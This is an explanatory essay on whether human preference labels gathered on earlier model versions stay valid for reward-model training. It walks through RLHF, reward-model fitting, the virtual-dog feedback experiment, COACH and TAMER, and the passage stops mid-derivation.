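# Whether human preference feedback on earlier policies stays valid for training reward models

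## How preference feedback trains a model, and three ways it can go out of date

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when people can recognise a good output but nobody can write a formula for one, as with a helpful answer or a faithful summary. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. Christiano, Leike and colleagues presented an influential early version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better.

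Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can judge, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second neural network, the reward model, on human choices and used its scores in place of further human judgments. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same procedure to language models that summarise Reddit posts. In both projects, people judged outputs from particular versions of the model being trained, and training then changed that model. Whether the old judgments are still a good guide to the changed model's outputs depends on how a judgment becomes a training signal.

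### One label's path through training

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. A checkpoint is a saved version of the policy.

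Suppose developers are training an assistant to summarise office email. The prompt is a thread in which a team moves its Monday meeting to Thursday because a client is visiting. The developers sample two summaries from the current checkpoint. Summary A is "Monday's meeting moves to Thursday because of a client visit", and summary B is "The team discusses its meeting". A labeller picks A. The prompt, the two summaries and the labeller's choice make up one preference label.

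That record often omits how strongly the person preferred A. Some labelling interfaces collect this on scales of five or eight points, but developers often reduce the rating to a simple choice before they fit the reward model. The label also does not show that A is a good summary. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are right or both are wrong.

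The developers next fit the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that already wrote summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y). To connect scores with choices they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, under which the probability that a person prefers A to B depends on the difference between the two scores:

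P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training loss for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the choice the person made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of about 0.69 that the labeller chooses A. The labeller did choose A, so the loss is about 0.37; it would have been about 1.17 if they had chosen B. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the labels, which for this pair means widening the gap between the scores. At a difference of 2.0, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

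The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between two scores. Lambert notes that adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same results as 1.2 and 0.4. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A score of 1.2 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other summaries, and the evidence for that ranking weakens as the summaries become less like the ones people compared. The labels are also noisy. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

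With the reward model in hand, the developers train the policy. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable. Stiennon and colleagues did not train on the bare score. They subtracted a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become twenty times as likely as the starting model to write a certain summary, the logarithm is about 3.0 and the penalty lowers the score by 0.3. If the two are equally likely to write a summary, the penalty is zero. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the starting model's. It is measured in nats when the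 logarithm is natural, as it is here.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the policy's outputs from straying too far from those the reward model was trained on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which they built on, also says that the reward model is valid only within a certain range. It adds a reason specific to its task of continuing a text in a given style: people judged the style, while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. So the designers of the pipeline already expected the reward model to become less accurate as the policy changed, and they penalized that change. The size of the penalty doesn't depend on whether the reward model scores the new outputs correctly.

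### Where the policy parts from the one that people judged

When the assistant writes summaries A and B, the policy that the labeller will judge is the same as the policy in training. If training waits while the labeller reads and the developers fit the reward model, the two stay the same until the first parameter update of the reinforcement-learning stage. After that, the updated policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and the scores guide each further update, without anyone needing to read the summaries. The early updates are small, but Zhao and colleagues point out that each token affects the model's choice of the next one, so a slight shift in one choice can change the rest of the response.

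In practice, people don't always judge the policy currently being trained. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected human comparisons and fitted the reward model asynchronously, so the policy could change after producing a clip but before a person judged it. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries for comparison from the current policy, the initial policy, human-written references and various baselines, so some labels didn't involve the current policy at all. Both groups fitted the reward model to all the comparisons gathered so far. Under this ordinary design, a reward model late in a project depends partly on judgments of policies that are no longer being trained.

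The KL penalty measures the policy's distance from π₀, the starting model, which is not always its distance from the outputs that people judged. In a first cycle of training, where all the labels are on outputs from π₀, the two distances are the same. They differ if the developers label in rounds, asking people to judge samples from later checkpoints. A policy can then be far from π₀ but close to the outputs in the latest batch of labels.

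### On-policy and online

Researchers use the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy", and "online" and "offline", to describe how fresh the data are, but they do not use them consistently. Zhao and colleagues define on-policy learning as updating a model on responses sampled from its current policy, with feedback on those same responses. In off-policy learning, the responses come from human demonstrations, another model, an existing set of ranked pairs, or an earlier version of the same policy. In reinforcement learning, "online" and "offline" usually distinguish a learner that keeps gathering data during training from one that works from a fixed dataset.

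RLHF uses two kinds of data, responses and human verdicts on them, which can differ in age. In the pipeline above, the reinforcement-learning stage is on-policy because the policy trains on summaries it has just written, but the human verdicts used to train the reward model may all be weeks old. The term "online" can obscure this difference, because it may refer only to the responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares algorithms that start from the same set of human preference labels. The online algorithm draws new responses from the policy and uses a preference model, a close relative of the reward model, to rank them. The offline algorithm trains only on the responses already in the dataset. Neither obtains new human verdicts. Stiennon and colleagues called their labelling "offline" because people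 did not label continuously while the policy trained, even though the team alternated between sending large batches to labellers and retraining its models.

The terms are clearer if "online collection" means only gathering human labels while the policy is training, and "offline collection" means only gathering them all beforehand. Earlier-policy feedback is feedback on a previous version's outputs, and current-policy feedback is feedback on the current version's outputs, regardless of which algorithm later uses the feedback.

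Practitioners have also loosened the meaning of "on-policy". In the strict sense, as Lambert explains, the data for an update come from the most recent version of the policy. People who collect preference data for language models use the term for data from the current family of models, which includes labels on a checkpoint from the previous stage of training. Tülu 3, an openly documented training project from 2024, used the term more loosely still, for data that mixed responses from the model being trained with responses from other models. Almost any human label on a language model's output is off-policy by the strict standard once the second update begins, so the practical dispute is about how far the model can move from the one that produced the labeled responses before the labels stop being valid.

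The question also arises without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's log-probability ratio, β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Standard DPO never samples from the policy during training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one common explanation for DPO's weaker results is that its training signal comes from responses written by previous or other models.

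### Three questions about an old label

Feedback can go out of date when the rater judged an output relative to the model's usual behaviour at the time. For example, a trainer might warmly praise a summary for including a meeting's new date when most of the assistant's summaries leave it out. Some months later, when every summary includes the date, the same trainer would not remark on it, so the stored praise overstates what that sentence is now worth. The risk is greatest when people rate or praise single outputs, because they need some standard to judge against and the model's usual performance is the easiest one to use. COACH, an algorithm for interactive training, assumes that feedback depends on the model's current behaviour in this way. In a comparison, the rater judges a response against the rejected one instead. The judgement that A is better than B can therefore stay true indefinitely,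 though it is of little help in choosing between two summaries that are both better than A.

A reward model can extrapolate wrongly from labels that are still true. Suppose early summaries are about ten words long, and labellers rightly prefer the longer ones because they leave less out. The reward model learns to give longer summaries higher scores. When a later checkpoint pads its summaries to eighty words with repetition, the reward model scores them highest of all, although the same labellers would still make the same choices on the old pairs. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this misgeneralisation. They attribute it to the scarcity of human feedback and to the neural network having to fill in values for inputs it never met in training. Reinforcement learning makes these errors matter more because it pushes the policy towards whatever scores well,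 even when the score is wrong. If this goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which is known as overoptimisation.

Preference labels can go out of date when the judges' standards change or the outputs become too hard to judge reliably. After a year of reading summaries, for example, labellers may come to prefer a bare list of decisions to the full sentences they used to choose. Their old labels are then wrong, and collecting new ones fixes the problem. But if the assistant has meanwhile moved on to two-hundred-page contracts, a labeller with ten minutes for each comparison may not notice that a fluent summary omits a penalty clause. In that case the new labels are less reliable, and an old label on a short email may be better evidence. The judges may also be different people. Chaudhari and colleagues observe that those who evaluate a finished model may not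 be those whose choices trained the reward model.

The three failures can occur together, and in each case the model scores well but people are disappointed, so developers need different checks to tell them apart. They can show labellers the original pairs again to see whether their standards have changed. One reversed verdict proves little, though, because the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with one another on only about 73% of the comparisons they used to check agreement. To test the reward model's extrapolation, developers need to compare its scores on new outputs with human verdicts, which are only as reliable as the judges' ability to assess those outputs. Relative judgement is harder to detect. Developers need to show the same output to people who are used to better or worse behaviour from the model, and stored preference labels seldom record what the labeller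 was used to.

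## Does a person's judgement depend on how the model behaves now?

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people judge a learner's action against its usual behaviour. They gave people different histories with a virtual dog and then showed them all the same action. They doubted the assumption, made by designers of earlier algorithms for interactive training, that a trainer's praise or scolding depends on the behaviour the trainer wants, regardless of what the learner currently does.

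### The virtual-dog experiment

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each level. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog went left, then up, then to the goal, which avoided the green squares but took longer than necessary. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

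After every step, the participant set a slider, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50. Labels along it marked degrees of punishment (scolding, a mild electric shock) and reward (praise, treats). The slider always started at "Do Nothing", which counted as zero.

Each participant watched three walks from the same starting square. The dog learned nothing from the feedback, because the researchers had scripted every walk. In the first two walks it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the alright route. The first step of that walk was therefore identical in all three groups, and only the dog's history differed. The participants rated that step as follows:

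| Dog's behaviour in the first two walks | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 |

MacGlashan and colleagues used Wilcoxon signed-rank tests and found that ratings differed significantly from zero in the bad group (Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided), the alright group (Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided) and the good group (Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided). The three groups also differed in a Kruskal-Wallis test (p < 0.01). In pairwise Mann-Whitney tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, the bad group differed from each of the others (both p < 0.01), but the alright and good groups did not differ significantly from each other.

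So people tended to reward the step if their dog had been walking through the green squares, and to punish it if the dog had been avoiding them. The evidence for the reward is weaker than the evidence for the difference between groups, since a Z of 1.71 would miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. The mean in the bad group is also far below the median, which is only possible if the lower half of the ratings averaged less than zero, so some participants punished the step even after two bad walks.

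The experiment covers one step of one simple task, and the paper doesn't report how many people took part. The researchers also told participants how good the dog was, so it's unclear whether the result came from what participants noticed or what they were told. The dog's scripted behaviour might also explain why the alright group gave the harshest ratings, because a dog that takes the same detour a third time, after its trainer has punished it twice, appears to be ignoring its trainer.

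Other researchers had already noticed that trainers praise a learner less as it improves. MacGlashan and colleagues cite Isbell and colleagues (2001), who let users of an online chat room train an agent, as well as Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) and Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015). Trainers might give less praise because good behaviour has come to seem normal, but they might also be tired. Fatigue is a poor explanation of the virtual-dog result, because it might leave the slider near zero but would not turn a reward into a punishment, and all three groups had seen only two short walks. It could still explain some of the decline in praise over longer sessions.

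### The advantage account

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that human feedback resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage. Its definition uses two others. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the learner takes action a in situation s and follows its policy π from then on. The state value V^π(s) is the total to expect if the learner follows π from the start, so it is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action:

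V^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

The advantage is the difference between the two:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Suppose a learner can choose between three actions in some situation, and the actions are worth 2, 5 and 8. As in the derivation by MacGlashan and colleagues, the learner already behaves optimally everywhere else, so these values stay fixed while it learns what to do here.

| Probability of the worst, middle and best action | V | Advantage of worst | Advantage of middle | Advantage of best |
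|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.09 | −0.09 | +2.91 | +5.91 |
| one third each | 5.00 | −3.00 | 0.00 | +3.00 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 7.91 | −5.91 | −2.91 | +0.09 |

The middle action's value is always 5, but its advantage is about +3 when the learner usually does worse and about −3 when it usually does better. This is the change of sign the experiment was designed to detect. The last column shows praise tapering off. As the probability of the best action approaches 1, V approaches that action's value and its advantage shrinks to zero.

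*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that the advantage averages zero over the policy's own actions, because the average of Q under the policy is V. A trainer whose feedback exactly matched the advantage would therefore give a terrible policy and an excellent one the same average rating, zero, so developers couldn't use that average to tell whether the model was improving.

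The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) contrasts the advantage account with policy-independent models of feedback. One of these underlies TAMER, an interactive training method that treats feedback as the value of an action under a fixed, ideal policy. On that view, the dog's step should have earned the same rating in every group, but the ratings differed. The advantage account doesn't fit the numbers well either. The alright dog did what it always did, so its step should have earned about zero, and the good dog's lapse should have earned the lowest rating. Participants instead gave the alright dog −18.3 and the good dog −10.8. A mixture of standards would fit better, in which people give credit for improvement but still mark the dog down for missing the shortest route, which they had been asked to teach. The experiment is good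 evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but much weaker evidence that the advantage is the exact formula.

### Comparing complete responses

Most preference labels for language models come from comparisons, and a comparison can remove the shifting baseline. Suppose a labeller reads two complete responses to the same prompt, worth 8 and 5, and privately rates each against the model's usual response, worth V. The choice depends on the difference between the ratings:

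(8 − V) − (5 − V) = 3

V cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other. Against the weakest policy in the table above, the two ratings are 5.91 and 2.91, and against the strongest they are 0.09 and −2.91. Both gaps are 3, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the better response a 95% chance of being chosen in each case. If labellers judge this way, an old comparison stays valid after they get used to a better model.

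This works only if the two ratings share a baseline, and they may not if developers build pairs from stored ratings of single responses. Suppose a labeller gave the middle response +2.91 early in the project and the best response +0.09 near the end. Ranking the two by their ratings would put the worse response first. Star ratings, thumbs-up buttons and training on separate good-or-bad labels carry the same risk, because each label covers one response and there is no second rating to subtract. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a comparison method in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), trains on good-or-bad labels of this kind.

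People may also give losses more weight than gains, a tendency called loss aversion, which KTO builds in. If a shortfall counts double, the ratings measured against the strongest policy become 0.09 and −5.82. The gap grows to 5.91, and the predicted chance of choosing the better response rises from 95% to 99.7%. The order of the responses doesn't change as long as the better one always gets the higher rating, but the strength of the preference can depend on what the labeller was used to.

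*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar result formally. It compares two models of how people choose between segments, which are short stretches of an agent's behaviour. In the common model, people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. In the model the paper proposes, people judge each segment against optimal behaviour. The two models make identical predictions when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task with no chance events. A pair of complete responses to one prompt meets those conditions if developers treat each response as a single decision. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) observes that most language-model training treats responses this way, which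 largely removes the differences between models of preference.

### Comparing single steps

The cancellation can fail when people judge one step of an unfinished task, because the value of a step depends on what the policy will do next. For example, a model solving a maths problem might either try a clever substitution or begin a long routine calculation. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. An early checkpoint usually makes mistakes after the substitution, so it succeeds 20% of the time with the substitution and 50% with the routine method. After training, it succeeds 90% of the time with the substitution and 60% with the routine method.

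Early checkpoint: Q(substitution) − Q(routine) = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3

Later checkpoint: Q(substitution) − Q(routine) = 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3

A labeller who knows what the policy can do should prefer the routine step at first and the substitution later. Both steps start from the same point in the problem, so the baseline V still cancels, but the action values have changed because they include the policy's future behaviour. Each label was right for the checkpoint it concerned. A reward model trained only on the early label would keep steering the policy away from the substitution even after it became the better step. It could also stop the policy from improving, because a policy that avoids the substitution gets little practice at finishing the problem from there.

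Some automated labels depend on a particular model's behaviour by design. Kim and colleagues describe pipelines, based on a method called Math-Shepherd, that score an intermediate step by having a model finish the solution from there and recording how often the answer is correct. The score estimates Q for whichever model wrote the continuations. If the early checkpoint wrote them, the 20% and 50% would become labels in the training data.

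*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a similar reversal. Data from a suboptimal policy favour one state, which leads to a score of 10, while data from the optimal policy favour a different state, which leads to 20. An algorithm without information about which policy produced which data treats the contradiction as randomness in the environment and draws the wrong conclusion. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch, and they address it by storing each segment with the policy that produced it.

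Kim and colleagues extend the argument to language models. They argue that people judge a partial solution by imagining how it will continue, so labellers who expect it to go well may prefer a different step from those who expect it to go badly. Their training method, RePO, accounts for the policy that wrote each response. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached a length-controlled win rate of 36.6% with RePO and 23.9% with DPO. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 55.1% with RePO and 32.9% with DPO.

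However, little of that improvement seems to come from knowing the policy. A variant of RePO that ignores which policy wrote the data scored 35.0% and 51.7%. The preference data for this test were also synthetic. The results show that the method can work, but not that human labellers imagine continuations the way Kim and colleagues suppose.

Letting people see how a step turned out does not fully solve the problem. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where a risky action leads to a good outcome 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral outcome. Their small dataset contains four comparisons, and in three of them the risky action turned out well in the preferred segment. The standard reward model divides the credit among the steps of the preferred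 segment, so it scores the risky action above the safe one, although the safe one is better on average. Gao and colleagues instead make the reward for a step depend on what followed it, then average over likely futures, which they estimate from a larger, unlabelled dataset. They note that policy improvement is a common reason for the labelled and unlabelled data to differ. The averaging therefore works best when the futures resemble those the current policy would produce.

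### Regret and the choice of benchmark

Labels on single steps would not go out of date in this way if people judged them against the best possible behaviour. That is the assumption in Knox and colleagues' 2022 model, which is based on regret. The regret of a segment is the amount of expected reward its actions give up compared with optimal choices:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1)

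The sum runs over the steps of the segment, and the asterisks mark values calculated under optimal behaviour from that point on. The current policy doesn't appear in either formula. In the example with actions of value 2, 5 and 8, the middle action has a regret of 3 however the learner behaves.

In one example, Knox and colleagues compare two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Partial return ranks the first clip higher because only the second contains any damage. Regret ranks the second higher, and Knox and colleagues expect most people to agree.

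To test the model, they taught people the rules and scoring of a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually lost one or two for each move. The participants then chose between pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted choices it had not been fitted to, using a loss where lower is better and guessing gives 0.69. The loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. This supports the idea that people look beyond the rewards within a segment, but it can't show whether they use the current policy as their benchmark, because neither model did.

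The two benchmarks lead to different labels for the maths problem. If 90% and 60% are the best success rates that any policy could achieve, the substitution is preferred under the regret model from the start, even though the early checkpoint will fail four times out of five after choosing it. That label remains correct throughout training, but a developer who acts on it early will make the model worse until it learns to finish the method. A label based on the current policy is a better guide at first but has to be replaced later. Cho and colleagues use a hybrid, V\*(s) − Q^π(s, a), which keeps the optimal policy as the benchmark but values each step by what the policy that produced the data would go on to do. In the maths example, the preference under the hybrid reverses, as the current-policy label does.

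*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens if people judge by regret while developers fit the usual reward model. The scores then approximate the advantage under the optimal policy. If the approximation were perfect, choosing the highest-scoring action at every step would be optimal, and no further labels would be necessary. The paper suggests reading the fine-tuning of systems such as ChatGPT this way. If the scores instead approximated the advantage under the current policy, the highest-scoring action would be the best choice only if the model went on behaving as it does now. Developers would need new scores once training changed the model's behaviour in later steps.

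The regret model also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true where people have less expertise. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) drop this assumption in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. They assume instead that a person judges a segment by adding its rewards to the future reward they expect to follow. A labeller who hasn't noticed that the model has improved would still prefer the routine calculation, and a new label from them would be no better than an old one. Marklund and Van Roy show that an algorithm can still infer people's goals from such choices, whatever those people believe.

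People's choice of benchmark can be influenced. In experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, participants closely followed a chosen model of preference after being trained in it, or when the screen showed the relevant calculations. Rewording the question also helped, but only for some models and settings. When participants in a follow-up experiment had to apply their training to a new task, they failed to conform to one of the models, and the researchers suggest that the procedure may have been too tiring. Still, developers who collect labels on single steps could at least tell people whether to judge a step for the present model or for an ideal one.

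Evidence about people who label language-model outputs is less direct. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Treiman and colleagues, who found that annotators often change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. This resembles the behaviour of the virtual-dog trainers, who were trying to improve the dog as well as rate it. But the finding does not show that labellers' judgements vary with the quality of the model's usual output. To test that, researchers could have one group of labellers read twenty summaries from a weak checkpoint and another group read twenty from a strong one. Both groups would then rate the same new summary and choose between the same two other summaries. If labellers subtract the model's usual quality when they rate a summary, the groups should give different ratings but make the same choices.

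## COACH and the reuse of old feedback in interactive training

MacGlashan and colleagues designed Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) to make use of feedback that judges an action against the learner's usual behaviour. A person watches the learner act and praises or criticises it. COACH updates the policy after each piece of feedback and then discards the feedback, so it learns almost entirely from feedback on current behaviour. Later versions store the feedback and train on it repeatedly. This saves the trainer effort, but the policy also learns from feedback on how it used to behave.

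### A trainer in place of the critic

COACH adapts a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms known as actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second component that estimates V(s), the future reward to expect from each state. After every action, the critic compares what happened with what it expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the action turned out better than expected and the algorithm makes it more probable. Luck affects each single δ, but its average for a given action equals the action's advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if human feedback also resembles the advantage, it can take the place of δ, and the algorithm then needs neither a critic nor a reward function.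 The update becomes:

Δθ = α f ∇log π(a | s)

The policy's parameters are θ, the learning rate is α and the trainer's feedback is f. The gradient ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that most increases the probability of the action just taken. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, and criticism in the opposite one.

Take the earlier example of a state with three actions worth 2, 5 and 8, and a learner that picks each a third of the time. The learner has one score per action, all starting at zero, and each probability is proportional to e raised to the score (a softmax policy). It happens to pick the best action. The trainer judges this against the average of 5 and gives +3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the scores change as follows:

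best action: 0.1 × 3 × (1 − 1/3) = +0.2

each other action: −0.1 × 3 × 1/3 = −0.1

After one update, the best action's probability rises from 33.3% to 40.3%, and the learner's average rises from 5 to about 5.3. The correct feedback for that action is now only +2.7, and for the middle action it has dropped from 0 to −0.3, so the trainer's first feedback is already slightly out of date.

The argument for convergence rests on the policy gradient theorem of Sutton and colleagues, which gives the slope of the expected reward ρ with respect to the parameters:

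∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

The weight d(s) reflects how often the current policy visits each state. A learner can follow this slope without computing the sums, because by acting it samples states and actions at the right rates. If f equals Q on average, the average COACH update therefore increases the expected reward. Subtracting any quantity v(s) that is the same for every action in a state makes no difference on average, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

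Σ_a ∇π(a | s) v(s) = v(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = v(s) ∇1 = 0

The advantage is Q minus the value of the state, which does not depend on the action chosen, so feedback equal to the advantage works as well as feedback equal to Q. With such feedback, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might be better.

To give the exact advantage, a trainer would have to know the learner's action probabilities, but MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that real trainers can only estimate these from the learner's behavior. Subtracting 5 from every rating in a state doesn't change the average update, but an error that differs between actions can point the update in the wrong direction.

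### Feedback that arrives late

People respond to an event about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after it happens. The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues used made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made between 6 and 24 more decisions by the time feedback arrived. Their real-time version of COACH applies feedback to the decision made d steps earlier. They set d to 6, a delay of 0.198 seconds, which is at the short end of the range.

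An eligibility trace covers slower responses. It is a running total e of the gradients of past decisions, which shrinks by a factor λ at every step:

e ← λe + ∇log π(a | s), for the action and state d steps ago

θ ← θ + α f e

With λ at 0.95, a decision's share of the credit halves roughly every 0.45 seconds. If the trainer takes 0.8 seconds to respond to a decision, it still gets about 40% of the full weight, although more recent decisions get more. For strong praise, the researchers used a second trace with λ at 0.9999, whose half-life is nearly four minutes, so a trainer could reward a whole sequence of behaviour at once.

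Even live feedback is therefore about a slightly earlier policy. The algorithm applies it to the current parameters without adjusting for the difference, which is reasonable when the policy has had only a fifth of a second to change.

### The TurtleBot study and TAMER's unlearning

MacGlashan and colleagues tested real-time COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could drive forwards or backwards, turn either way or do nothing. A co-author trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller, whose buttons gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1.

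The trainer taught the robot five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. Three were simple: following the ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when it was far but backing off when it was near. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach and turn away from each object separately, then put both objects out so that it would go back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then gave the robot +4 feedback.

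COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including time to check that it worked. The trainer tapered praise as the robot improved. The results are qualitative, with no reported success rates, and come from a single trainer who knew the algorithm. The convergence argument above doesn't cover the variant of the update that the robot ran, which changes the action scores directly.

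COACH was compared with TAMER, an earlier method that treats feedback as independent of the learner's policy. Poole and Lee (2021) describe its steps in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*. TAMER fits a model ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback for each action, and always takes the action with the highest prediction. When it receives feedback H, it adjusts the model to reduce the error H − ĥ(s, a). To account for response delay, it spreads credit over recent actions, usually evenly over those taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the feedback. At 33 milliseconds per decision, each of these actions gets about 5.5% of the credit. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER as a replacement for the reward, and COACH as guidance that acts on the gradient.

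TAMER learned only the three simple behaviours, and it tended to lose earlier ones as the trainer taught new ones. To show why, MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which the robot should stay still whenever it sees the ball and drive forward if it sees only the cylinder. The trainer first used many rapid rewards, which added up to a large signal, to teach it to stay still, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

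Suppose, hypothetically, that TAMER predicts a reward of 6 for staying and 4 for driving. If the trainer praises staying with a reward of 1, the error is 1 − 6 = −5. Correcting half of that error lowers the prediction for staying to 3.5, below the prediction for driving. COACH would have made staying more probable, because any positive feedback f raises the probability of the action it follows.

In this case TAMER goes wrong by combining old and new feedback as if they were on one scale. The trainer gave the early rewards before the robot knew what to do and the last one after it had learned. But this case is extreme, and TAMER's designers argued that TAMER could cope with shifting feedback because it keeps updating its predictions. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* agrees that this might work if the predictions kept pace with the advantage.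 TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback in the paper's own test on a 10-by-10 grid, but the paper notes that it did well with such feedback in other experiments.

### Replaying feedback after the policy has changed

COACH wastes much of its trainer's feedback by using each piece only once. This is a serious problem for neural networks, which need many updates to learn from raw images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee et al., 2019) addressed it with Deep COACH, which stores the feedback in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it.

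Each item in the buffer is a window of up to ten consecutive steps, ending with a step that received feedback from the trainer. For every step, Deep COACH records the state, the action and the probability the policy gave that action at the time. At each update, it draws 16 windows, computes an eligibility trace for each, multiplies the trace by the feedback at the end of the window and averages the results. The buffer had no size limit, so feedback from the first minute of training could still affect the policy in the last minute.

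By then the policy may choose actions at very different rates. Deep COACH corrects for this with an importance ratio, which multiplies each stored gradient:

ratio = π_now(a | s) / π_then(a | s)

If the policy chose an action half the time when the trainer judged it but would choose it only a tenth of the time now, the ratio of new to old probability is 0.2, and the stored gradient counts for a fifth as much. The ratio doesn't change the feedback. In ordinary actor-critic learning, the critic can re-estimate an old action's value after the policy has changed, but in Deep COACH the critic is a person, and the stored feedback is still the verdict they gave several minutes ago.

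How much damage this does depends on which part of the verdict has gone out of date. Suppose the trainer gave exact advantages under an old policy, so that the stored feedback is Q_old − V_old, and suppose the buffer holds feedback on every action in some state, in proportion to how often the old policy took it. The importance ratio cancels the old probabilities, and the average update is:

Σ_a ∇π_now(a | s) Q_old(s, a) − V_old(s) Σ_a ∇π_now(a | s)

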